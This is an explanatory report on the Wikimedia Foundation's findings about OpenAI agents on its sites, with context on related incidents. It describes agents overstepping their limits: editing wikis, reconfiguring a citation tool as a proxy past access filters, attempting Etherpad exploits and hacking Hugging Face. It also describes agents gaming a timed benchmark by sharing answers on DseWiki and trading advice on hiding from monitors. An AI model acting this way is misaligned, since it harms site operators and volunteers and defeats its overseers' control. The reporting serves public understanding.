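# Unauthorized activity by OpenAI agents on Wikimedia platforms, reported in October 2026

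## What Wikimedia reported, and why it went looking

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found AI agents acting on its websites without permission. It believes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, operated them. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, described three kinds of activity in the announcement, which was posted on the Foundation's website. The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis, almost always on practice pages that general readers do not see, though a few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. They also tried and failed to exploit Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, to fetch data from other websites. Finally, they sent millions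 of automated requests. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the Wikidata Query Service, which answers structured queries about the facts in Wikimedia's database.

The Foundation reported the activity in October 2026, but the activity itself happened earlier. The outage provides the firmest date for any of it. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, an article for the security news site The Record, links to the Foundation's incident page, which is dated 13 May 2026. Nearly five months passed before the Foundation publicly connected the outage with OpenAI's agents, and even then it named them only as a possible contributor. Greig also links to the Foundation's list of the edits, a data file whose name dates the list to 4 October. The edits were made before then.

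### Who runs the sites and who edits them

A wiki is a website whose pages visitors can edit. The Foundation, based in California, hosts several. Wikipedia, the best known, has more than 67 million articles in over 300 languages. Wikimedia Commons holds images and other media files, and Wikidata holds facts, such as a town's population or a painter's birth date, in a form that programs can read. The Foundation also runs the projects' servers, their APIs (interfaces through which programs request data) and community tools like Etherpad.

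Volunteers, rather than the Foundation's staff, write almost all of the articles. They also check one another's changes, undo the bad ones and debate the rules. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of the German association that supports the projects, reports about 37,000 volunteers on the German-language Wikipedia alone in an average month, some 5,000 of them especially active. Staff maintain the software and servers and handle security. When an agent misbehaves, the volunteer editors and the Foundation's security teams, in Deckelmann's words, "have to detect and undo that activity".

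People have long used bots, programs that edit automatically, on Wikipedia. The rules allow this if the operator first discloses the bot and gets the community's approval. Nobody had sought that approval for the agents in the October statement.

Volunteers had dealt with an unwelcome agent before. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, from March 2026, describes one that wrote articles on subjects such as scalable oversight until editors caught it and banned it. It then published blog posts complaining about the ban. Gizmodo reported that its operator, Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction" and admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Volunteers probably pay far less attention to practice pages and a note-taking tool than to articles, which they check all day, and Deckelmann's team had to investigate to find what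 OpenAI's agents had left there.

Jacobs knew which website his agent was working on, but people who run agents may not. The person who starts an agent gives it a goal. The model then chooses an action, such as opening a page or running a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Nobody has to pick the websites in advance. AI companies run very large numbers of agents this way while they train and evaluate models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company was reviewing its "agents' use of internet access during training and evaluation". The tasks can be mundane. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

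An agent doing a task like that has ordinary reasons to look something up in Wikidata. The Foundation and the newspapers both used the word "rogue", a loose label for an agent that goes beyond what people expected of it, for instance by trying to turn someone else's citation tool into a relay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, and the disclosures after it

The alarm was first raised by an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose online platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with weakened safeguards, because it assumed the agents could not get out of their test environments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board when they should have worked separately, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation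 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. They got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

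OpenAI and other companies then made more disclosures. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), written for the Associated Press, gives dates for many of them. The September and October entries below also draw on other reports.

- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion about a week earlier.
- **30 July:** Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. It had found the cases by going through more than 141,000 test runs.
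- **5 August:** Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet because of a misconfigured test and had hacked another company.
- **By 7 September:** OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki, DseWiki, earlier in the year. It did so only after Reuters had broken the story, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.
- **9 September:** Fortune reported traces of rogue OpenAI agents on 12 more websites.
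- **17 September:** OpenAI described six further incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.
- **18 September:** Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test.
- **24 September:** Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June.
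- **25 September:** OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack the site of the Education Department's civil rights office, by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI.
- **The week before 5 October:** Researchers said that OpenAI agents had scraped data from the websites of more than 50 organisations over six months, as Greig reports.
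- **5 October:** The Wikimedia Foundation published its findings.
- **16 October:** OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them "critical", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused training of its most advanced models on 26 September. Two days later, it postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns.

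Deckelmann's team started looking after reading reports that, according to Greig, described agents trying to break into websites and online services to use them for unrelated tasks. Muncaster links to one example, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked RubyGems, a site for sharing code written in the Ruby programming language.

Some of the September cases must have looked familiar to people who run wikis. From May to July, according to Fortune, agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times and posted links there for each other. At Vanderbilt University, they requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests left their queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a publicly readable log. Neither site was connected to the agents' tasks, but both were open to the public, as the Foundation's sites are. The Foundation hosts wikis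 that almost anyone can edit, as well as Etherpad, where people can leave text for each other, so it had good reason to check for similar activity.

Wikimedia also had reason not to wait for OpenAI to notify it. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the Medicare incident, which was three months old when he made it public. OpenAI also took months to discover or disclose the two "critical" incidents in its October batch. When Reuters found that agents had used at least ten sites besides the German wiki, OpenAI replied that nothing else its broader review had found by then matched the Hugging Face break-in in "severity or scale". A few edits to a citation tool, or a failed attempt on a note-taking service, could fall well below that threshold and still matter a lot to the people who maintain those tools. The review was also enormous, with OpenAI putting the records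 at 50 petabytes and the cost at more than 500,000 US dollars a day, according to Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents.

### What the inquiry covered, and what it did not find

The Foundation looked into whether AI agents had affected Wikimedia as they had affected others, "focusing on those operated by OpenAI", according to extracts from the statement in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). That focus made sense in the autumn of 2026, since most of the cases on record involved OpenAI, but it means we can learn very little from the results about anyone else's agents. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all admitted by then that their models had hacked outside organisations. Those admissions concerned cybersecurity tests, and nothing in them points to Wikimedia, but an inquiry focused on OpenAI could hardly have shown whether agents run by these companies,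 or by private operators like Jacobs, had affected Wikimedia too.

Because Wikimedia searched specifically for OpenAI's agents, its statement also cannot show that they were its worst or most numerous visitors.

The Foundation "did not find any evidence" that agents had used its systems to coordinate with one another. It also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

Some agents, also likely OpenAI's, wrote notes about their tasks on Wikimedia's Etherpad, but the Foundation judged that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". That is surprising, because coordination might be expected to begin with such notes. Coordination had made the Hugging Face attack so alarming, and agents had also left each other links on the chemistry wiki. The Foundation's judgement is harder to make than a finding that no notes existed, because it depends on what other agents did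 with them.

The finding about compromise is more straightforward, but it covers only whether agents succeeded in breaking in. Agents tried to exploit Etherpad and failed. The finding also doesn't cover the load on the servers, since traffic can slow or stop a service without anyone breaking into it.

The reliability of the negative findings depends on how thorough the search was, and Deckelmann acknowledged that it had been hard. She wrote of "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity", and said that the Foundation was concerned about "what could have occurred here". The Foundation could examine its own systems, but OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing and why. OpenAI told Reuters that it was now working with the Foundation to analyse the activity (*OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, Business Standard,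 2026).

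## Edits to the wikis: practice pages and a citation tool

Most of the evidence in this case is in server logs that only the Foundation or OpenAI can read. The edits are an exception, because a wiki keeps a public record of every change. Greig also links to a list of the edits, which the Foundation posted publicly as a CSV file on its security website.

Neither Greig nor Bot Mutiny reports how many edits the list contains, which wikis they were on, when they were made or what kinds of account the agents used, and no other news report on the October statement seems to have analysed the list. Deckelmann gave rough figures for the automated traffic ("millions" of requests and "hundreds of thousands" of queries). For the edits, Bot Mutiny's report gives only her phrase "almost all" for the sandbox tests and its own "a few" for the changes to the citation tool.

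Judging by the agents' activity on other wikis, the number of test edits to Wikimedia's projects could be small or very large. Agents edited the high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times, but made more than 15,000 edits to the German DseWiki in about two months, according to Business Today (2026). Thirty edits across Wikimedia's projects would be of minor interest, while 15,000 would take a lot of work to clean up, even on pages that hardly anyone reads. The dates of the Wikimedia edits would also be useful. The activity on DseWiki reportedly began in May, and an overlap would suggest that the same batch of agents visited both.

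### How a wiki records an edit

When someone saves a change to a Wikimedia page, the software stores a new version and keeps the old one. It labels each version with a number, the time it was saved, the account name and any short comment the editor wrote. The page's "history" tab lists every version, and anyone can compare two of them to see which characters differ.

An edit stays in a page's history after someone undoes it. If an agent adds "hello" to a practice page and a volunteer removes it, the page looks as it did before, but its history has two more entries, one for the addition and one for the removal. Administrators can hide an old version, for instance because it contains somebody's phone number, but a log normally shows that they did so.

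The edits are the easiest evidence in the case to check. A reader who doubts an entry in the Foundation's list can look for the matching version in the page's history and see what changed. Nobody outside the Foundation can check its request counts in a similar way.

The history is much less informative about who made an edit. Editors who weren't logged in used to appear under their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. From 2014, an automated social media account used these addresses to post every Wikipedia change that came from the US Congress's network. But the address identified only the network, so a visiting journalist or tourist could have made the change. Wikimedia has since replaced the public address with an automatically generated account name, and only some staff and trusted volunteers can look up the address behind it.

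About half of the messages on DseWiki came from users whose names suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can register a name like that. The public record is therefore good evidence of what an edit changed, but rather weak evidence that an OpenAI agent made it. The list also contains only the edits that the Foundation's investigators recognised, so it could easily omit an agent that used an unremarkable name and left nothing odd behind.

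### The sandbox edits

Nearly all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice pages on wikis. Wikipedia has shared sandboxes where newcomers can try out the editing software, and a program clears them regularly. Registered editors can also have their own, which they often use to draft articles.

A test edit in a sandbox is about the mildest thing an agent could do on a wiki. It changes no article, so it misinforms nobody, and people often make such edits. The agents lacked the community approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, but if the list contained nothing else, the edits would seem little more than a nuisance.

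An agent making a test edit was most likely checking whether it could save anything. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post from 4 September about DseWiki, describes agents that were working on a web research benchmark with "(supposedly) controlled access to the Web". They worked out that they could update public wikis, then spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there. An agent that discovers this has to make its first edit somewhere, and a page that invites test edits is an obvious place. A month before the Foundation published its findings, Willison also mentioned hints that agents had affected many other wikis.

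On this reading, the sandbox edits could have been the start of something worse. However, the Foundation found no evidence that the agents went on to coordinate through its systems, and many of them may have tried an edit, seen that it worked and had no further use for it.

The edits show that these agents could do more than read. The agents on DseWiki reportedly had only read access to the internet and got round this through a flaw in the website. Agents wouldn't need such a flaw to edit Wikimedia's wikis, which accept edits from almost anyone. If OpenAI meant to give the agents that visited Wikimedia only read access, the restriction failed there as well. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly what access those agents had.

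### How a citation tool could become a proxy

The few edits to the citation tool's configuration are more worrying.

Wikipedia's articles depend on references, which are tedious to type by hand. With a citation tool, an editor pastes in the web address of a source, such as a newspaper article. The tool's server fetches the source, looks for its title, author, date and publisher, and sends back a formatted reference, which the editor puts into the page.

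The server contacts the newspaper's website on the editor's behalf, so the visit comes from the server rather than the editor's computer. A server that fetches things for other people in this way is called a proxy. Many proxies are legitimate. Companies and universities, for example, run them to filter traffic or give people access to journals. A citation tool is a limited kind of proxy, since it normally returns only the few details that belong in a reference.

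An AI developer that wants to limit what an agent can reach might allow it to visit some websites and block the rest. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate for the allowed list because it's useful for so many tasks. But if a service on an allowed site will fetch pages from anywhere, the agent may be able to use it to get the contents of a page on a blocked site, and the developer's filter will register only a visit to the allowed site.

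Another possible use is to hide where requests come from. The agents on DseWiki discussed ways to conceal what they were doing, including Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays to make its origin hard to trace. A proxy also partly hides the origin of a request, and a website that blocks an AI company's servers might well accept a request from Wikimedia. It is unclear which of these uses, if either, mattered here.

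A citation tool normally returns details such as a title and a date, which are rarely what an agent is looking for, so it would be a poor proxy. That may be why the agents changed its configuration. If the settings determine which parts of a page the tool reads and returns, changing them could make it return other material. This explanation fits the Foundation's account well, but it is based on how such tools work in general, not on the actual edits.

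Security engineers call the general weakness server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send requests that its owner never intended. In its most dangerous form, an outsider uses the server to reach machines on the owner's internal network. Deckelmann wrote that the edits were meant for fetching data from "remote services", which seems to mean other organisations' websites. The October statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not suggest that the agents used the citation tool to target Wikimedia's internal machines.

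### Which tool it was

Bot Mutiny, Greig and Reuters all mention a citation tool without naming it. Two candidates are Citoid and Web2Cit, which Wikipedia's editors use.

Citoid is the standard citation tool. According to Dark Visitors' *Wikimedia*, an entry in a directory of automated web visitors, it takes a web address, ISBN or DOI (the permanent identifier of a scholarly article) and creates a formatted citation. It relies on software from Zotero, a free reference manager, to read web pages. Citoid runs as a service on the Foundation's own servers, as *Switch from restbase to rest-gateway for Citoid* shows. That page is on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's developers track their work.

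An agent can't reconfigure a service like that by editing a wiki page. The wikis do hold some Citoid settings, such as which reference template to use for a book or a news article, but normally only administrators can change them. These settings affect how a reference looks on the page, not what the server fetches.

Web2Cit seems a better fit. *User:Diegodlh/Web2Cit/script* describes it as a tool for collaboratively defining how software should extract citation details from websites, so people other than its developers have to be able to change its settings. A February 2023 note on Wikimedia Phabricator mentions an "edit" link to one of its configuration files. The same set of notes links to a Web2Cit results page on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the Wikimedia projects coordinate their work.

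Web2Cit fits the Foundation's account because someone can change how it behaves by editing. That makes it the more likely of the two tools, but this is an inference from how they work, and another citation tool with editable settings might fit just as well. The edits might also have come from installing Web2Cit, since editors enable its add-on for Wikipedia's editing window by adding code to a personal settings page. But that would hardly count as changing the tool's configuration, and it would be odd for a security team to call it potentially malicious. The names of the edited pages would probably settle the question.

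### How malicious the edits were

The Foundation said it believed that these "were potentially malicious edits" and that they "were intended to misuse this tool as a proxy". The second claim is firmer, because "potentially" applies only to the malice.

These claims rest on different evidence. The history records both the old and new settings, and someone who knows the tool can work out, with fair confidence, what the new ones would have made it do. The purpose has to be inferred from that. The inference would be strong if the change pointed the tool at a website that no Wikipedia editor would cite and set it to return the whole text, since it's hard to think of an innocent reason for that. It would be much weaker if the new settings were garbled, or looked like a newcomer had misunderstood the instructions. None of the news reports quotes the changed settings, so their readers have to rely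 on the Foundation's judgement. That judgement deserves some weight, because the Foundation's staff know their own tools and had just seen similar attempts on Etherpad.

"Malicious" is harder to apply to an agent than to a person. People who call a hacker malicious usually mean that he wanted to do damage or to profit at somebody's expense. An agent that needed a document for its task may have treated the citation tool as another way to get it, without any aim that concerned Wikimedia. The edits would still be unacceptable, because the settings of a shared tool affect other people who use it, and an editor who asked for a reference while the changes were in place could have got nonsense back. But "malicious" would then describe how the edits look to a security team rather than what the agent was trying to achieve. OpenAI may be able to say more about the agents' aims if it has kept the records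 of their tasks and intermediate reasoning.

Deckelmann said explicitly that the attempts to fetch data through Etherpad had failed. The passages in Bot Mutiny contain no such assurance about the citation tool, only the word "intended", so it is unclear whether the trick worked. The Foundation may not have known, or it may have seen no need to repeat itself.

The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. However, a citation tool fetches public web pages for anyone who asks, so an agent could have used it to obtain a page without breaking into anything. If the tool's logs still exist, they should show whether the server requested any unusual pages between the agents' edits and their reversal.

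### Misreadings in the press

Some reports made the edits sound like less than they were, and others like much more.

The agents saved their edits, on pages that general readers seldom see. Greig's article, like its headline, says instead that they "attempted to edit Wikipedia pages", and it adds that the edits "were not published". The confusion probably comes from Deckelmann's statement that the edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers". On Wikipedia, the button that saves an edit is labelled "Publish changes" in both sandboxes and articles.

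Greig may have been thinking of a system used by some wikis, including the German-language Wikipedia, that hides a newcomer's change to an article from most readers until an experienced editor approves it. But the wiki saves those changes too, and Deckelmann was describing the kind of page involved and did not mention any review. If the software had rejected the edits, they would not have been saved in any page's history.

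TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* errs in the other direction, and its text also calls the wikis "non-public". The Foundation does host a few private wikis for staff and certain committees, but outsiders can't read or edit them. To make changes there, agents would have needed somebody's account or a way past the login, which would be hard to reconcile with the Foundation's report of no sign of a compromise. Sandboxes are public, and anyone who knows the address can open one. The edits escaped notice because few people look there. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), an otherwise careful account, makes a looser version of the same claim when it defines a sandbox as an area where normal readers can't see the edits.

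TechSpot also reports that the agents apparently used these pages to fetch data from remote servers or to try to coordinate with each other. This conflates the sandbox edits with the changes to the citation tool, and treats the suspected purpose of those changes as something that happened. The Foundation said it had found no evidence of coordination.

The Foundation spoke of Wikimedia wikis in general, but some press reports used narrower terms. WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) refers to changes to "Wiki-Einträgen" (wiki entries), which most people would take to mean articles, so readers of the German-language press could easily have thought that agents had tampered with the encyclopedia. Greig's "Wikipedia pages" may mislead in a similar way. If the citation tool was Web2Cit, the edits to its configuration may well have been on Meta-Wiki rather than Wikipedia.

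The Swiss news site Watson went further, describing the activity as an attack in its headline, *KI-Agenten von OpenAI attackierten Wikipedia* (Schurter, 2026). The summary adds that OpenAI "liess" the agents do it, a German verb that can mean either that the company allowed the attack or that it arranged it. "Attack" is a fair word for the attempts on Etherpad, but it is an exaggeration for the citation tool and plainly wrong for test edits on practice pages. The Foundation did not accuse OpenAI of ordering any of these activities.

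The Reuters report carried by Business Standard was more accurate. It correctly separated the "potentially malicious edits" from the rest, but described them as edits "to a citation tool" and said the aim was probably to hijack it. The agents changed the tool's settings, and the Foundation suspected they wanted to use it to fetch data, which wouldn't require taking it away from anyone else.

Several accounts described the edits broadly correctly. Muncaster lists them among the agents' unauthorized actions and does not call them attempts or attacks. Januschewsky treats the sandbox edits and the citation tool separately and presents the proxy explanation as the Foundation's opinion. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) does the same. This Ukrainian report came out on 8 October, the same day as TechSpot's.

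## Notes and failed exploits on the Etherpad tool

Almost everything known about the agents' activity on Etherpad comes from a few sentences in the October statement. Unlike their wiki edits, which anyone can look up in the pages' histories, this activity left no public record.

### What Etherpad is and who can use it

Etherpad is open-source software for writing text together in a web browser. Each document, called a pad, has its own web address. Several people can type in a pad at once and see each other's words appear, with each author's text in a different colour. The software saves the text every few moments, and readers can use a slider to view earlier versions.

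Etherpad's website lists the Wikimedia Foundation as a user, for "collaborative drafting across editor communities". Volunteers use pads for events and shared drafts because two people can type in the same paragraph at the same time, which is difficult on a wiki page. One volunteer who made backups found 927 pads linked from the German-language Wikipedia alone, according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator.

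On a standard Etherpad installation, anyone can create a pad, and anyone who knows its address can read it, edit it and chat in it under any name. This openness makes Etherpad convenient. It also lets a stranger, or an AI agent with a web browser, leave text on somebody else's server without hacking anything, then collect it later or let someone else collect it.

Strangers also attract less attention on Etherpad than on a wiki. Volunteers patrol a wiki's list of recent changes, but Etherpad normally has no public list of pads. If nobody shares a pad's address, its author may be the only person who ever opens it.

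### The failed attempts

Bot Mutiny quotes the Foundation as saying that agents "made some unsuccessful attempts to compromise our public Etherpad". Agents also "unsuccessfully tried" to use the tool as a proxy.

Muncaster treats these as a single effort by the agents to compromise Etherpad and turn it into a proxy. That is probably right for at least some of them, since agents also seem to have wanted to use the citation tool as a proxy. But the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes do not connect the two as firmly, and some of the agents may have wanted something else, such as access to other people's pads.

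Etherpad was a less promising target than the citation tool because it mostly stores what people type rather than fetching web pages. An agent would probably have had to find a software flaw or an unusual installed feature to make it fetch one.

None of the news reports describes what the agents tried, or how often. The agents may have made a serious attempt that Wikimedia's security measures stopped, or just sent a few requests for a function that Etherpad doesn't have. Both would count as failures, but the first would be much more worrying for the Foundation.

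### The notes

The agents that wrote notes used Etherpad roughly as intended. Deckelmann described them as "other agents", also "likely operated by OpenAI", that "took notes about their tasks". The Foundation said it believed that OpenAI had operated the agents that attempted the break-ins. "Likely" sounds slightly weaker than "believe", though neither word expresses certainty. Muncaster writes without qualification that the team "discovered" OpenAI agents attempting the break-ins, and does not mention the notes.

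A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context, and a long task can easily produce more than that. Many agents therefore store notes elsewhere and reread them when needed. In a June 2025 blog post, Willison discussed this practice under the name "context offloading", giving the example of coding agents that keep their plans in a file.

These agents took their notes on a public website, which is odder because an agent can usually save files in its own test environment. Perhaps these agents couldn't, or were just trying out a tool they had come across. They may also have left the notes for other agents to find.

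### When notes become coordination

A note that an agent leaves on a pad becomes coordination only if another agent reads it and acts on it. For example, if one agent writes that it found a figure in a government table, another might reply, correct the figure, or go straight to the table without searching for it. If nobody else opens the pad, the note can serve only as a record for the agent that wrote it.

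A log showing two visitors on one pad would not establish that two agents had used it, because the same agent might have returned under a different name or from a different address. Similar notes on two pads would also be weak evidence that agents had read each other's work, because two copies of the same model, given the same question, could easily write nearly the same thing independently.

The Foundation's finding of no coordination is fairly convincing for exchanges that would have been visible on the pads, such as one agent answering another. It is less convincing for agents that only read the pads, because a pad's history shows who typed what but not who viewed it. The server may have logged visits, but Wikimedia's logs would show only that someone had opened the page. OpenAI's records would be needed to show whether an agent had read an answer there and then submitted it in one of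 OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff took part in the investigation. The investigators found that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on their unsanctioned message board.

Some of the Etherpad notes may also have been deleted before anyone looked for them. Archive Team's *Wikimedia Etherpad* records that Wikimedia's developers planned to delete every pad in 2026 and postponed this several times, eventually to the end of May. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies websites at risk of disappearing, had saved 9,534 of the pads. A notice discussed on Wikimedia Phabricator also warned users that the service might delete a pad 90 days after its creation. A pad created on 1 July would have reached that age on 29 September,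 six days before the Foundation published its findings.

The service could lose text even without a planned deletion. In another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, someone familiar with the service's database explained that a restart might destroy some pads or recent changes, and that the staff had no way to tell which. The Foundation evidently had some record of the agents' notes, since it described them. But that record may have been incomplete, and a missing reply could make an exchange look like one agent's notes to itself.

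### The message board on DseWiki

Coordination is much easier to see on DseWiki, the German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes a largely inactive site, about 25 years old, that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The site has no connection to the Foundation, and TechSpot notes that it is not the German Wikipedia, although some descriptions had suggested it was.

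Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their study of the site on 4 September 2026. Von Arx heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. Willison (2026) quotes their account of the method in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the open internet for AI agents. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of website software an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. Its suggestions included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and they used a script to explore each category. They then collected the messages they found and published the data so others can check their interpretation.

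Other outlets gave different figures from Reuters' count of more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, including roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts all 18,000 on DseWiki, which looks like a mix-up of the two totals. It also reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, though the number of agents may differ because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

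The agents' first known activity was on 11 May, according to Willison's timeline, when they posted "test link" edits on the sandbox page of another wiki. They began leaving collections of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started to clean up what must have looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of more than one a minute. They stopped on 22 June, then made a last burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

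These dates also explain why some reports say the activity lasted six weeks and others two months. The edits on DseWiki span a little under six weeks. Two months is a high estimate, even counting from the test edits on the other wiki.

The agents left each other answers so that they could finish a timed web research test. An agent that finds an answer on a wiki page doesn't have to do the research itself, so the test no longer measures its research ability. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents also exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

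The clearest evidence of coordination is the agents' response to the moderator. On 19 June, agents noticed the moderator deleting pages and made backup copies. One posted a notice that a clean-up seemed to be under way and told readers where to look if the page vanished. An agent keeping a diary would have no reason to post such a notice. The agents were following events on the wiki and writing for others who would come later.

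The moderator plainly noticed some of this before late August, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody did. Outsiders seem not to have realised until then that the spam came from AI agents helping each other with a test.

### Who ran the agents on DseWiki

The researchers had several kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, some of it rather weak. Besides the account names, which anyone could have chosen, they found that about 98.5% of the suspected agent edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service that OpenAI uses heavily. Many other companies also use Azure, and anyone can rent a server there.

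The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, and visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after those visits. According to Nolan, the researchers think OpenAI employees had probably discovered what the agents were doing and shut them down. An impostor could have copied the names and rented the servers, but would have had no obvious reason to stop just after the visits. The burst in July complicates this interpretation slightly, though it may have come from a different group of agents or from some that OpenAI had missed.

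OpenAI confirmed the incident and described it as a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. Von Arx told Reuters that it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted" the agents to use the wiki, as tbreak reports.

### How far the comparison goes

According to Greig, the Foundation noted that OpenAI's agents had been seen compromising public platforms to communicate with one another. His article links that remark to a report about DseWiki. There were other cases by then. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Fortune reported that agents had worked on the Iowa cancer question on simple text-sharing sites, which are probably more like Etherpad than any wiki is.

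The timing also hints at a connection, though the published accounts give no dates for the Etherpad notes, which may be from a different period. The message board that agents later used in the Hugging Face attack dates from around 8 May, according to Willison. The test edits that preceded the takeover of DseWiki were made on 11 May, and the Wikidata outage occurred on 13 May.

Similar agents used another open website to help each other that spring, so the Foundation had good reason to investigate when it found notes on its Etherpad tool. But these notes may have served a different purpose. The agents on DseWiki had a strong incentive to share because they were taking the same timed test. If the agents on Etherpad had unrelated tasks, they would have had little use for each other's notes.

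The agents would also have had more trouble finding each other's notes. A wiki usually lists its recent changes, so an agent can quickly see what others have written. On Etherpad, it would need to know or guess a pad's address, though copies of the same model might well think of the same obvious title. Willison wonders whether training taught the agents to go to DseWiki in particular, since agents that found answers there would have scored better and training reinforces whatever leads to a good score. He offers this only as a possibility and asks OpenAI to confirm it. If it is true, something similar could have happened with a pad.

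We also can't infer from DseWiki how often an agent's notes turn into a conversation, because the researchers were looking for traces of agents, and thousands of messages on a dead wiki are hard to miss. An agent that wrote three lines on a pad and never came back would probably not have made the news. There may be many such notes on the internet, and the ones on Wikimedia's Etherpad may be of the same kind. The text of the notes would help show whether they were part of a conversation, particularly if any of them addressed a reader.

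## Automated requests, crawling and their cost

The agents almost certainly read far more on Wikimedia's sites than they wrote. According to the October statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, they sent "millions of automated requests" to the public APIs and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Wikimedia publishes its material for people and programs to read, so a single request of this kind does no harm, but the Foundation was worried about the cost of so many.

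### Requests, pages and queries

An agent looking up the population of Des Moines, Iowa, can request the city's entry from Wikidata's API, which returns the data without menus or pictures. It can also fetch the web page a human visitor would see and extract the number from it. Crawlers fetch such pages in bulk, usually by following links from one page to the next.

The Query Service is for questions that no single page answers, such as which towns in Iowa have more than 50,000 inhabitants. The database has to find every town in Iowa, look up its population and discard the small ones. Iowa has more than 900 towns, so this short query can require 900 or more lookups. If the agent leaves Iowa out of the query, the database will start working through towns worldwide.

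Other data services set different limits for single-record lookups and searches. Crossref, which registers DOIs for academic publishers, lets ordinary users look up five single records a second. Its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* sets lower limits for searches that can return many records, because they use more resources.

Agents could easily be heavy users of a query service. When a query times out, an agent can rewrite and resend it within seconds, while a researcher may give up after a few more tries. An agent's developer may also be running hundreds of copies on the same question. If 1,200 agents, the number METR counted on the message board in the Hugging Face case, had each sent 200 queries, the total would have been 240,000, enough to match the Foundation's count without any agent trying to cause trouble. The news reports don't describe the queries,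 which may have been simple.

### Why crawlers cost more than readers

Wikimedia can serve a huge number of readers cheaply because they tend to want the same pages. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), three members of the Foundation's staff, explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that when someone opens an article, the nearest data centre keeps a copy, called a cached copy, and serves it to the next reader. If nobody has opened the article for a while, the request has to travel to a core data centre, which uses much more of the Foundation's resources. Wikimedia has two core data centres and five that only hold cached copies, according to Petrillo and Müller's July 2025 slides, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*.

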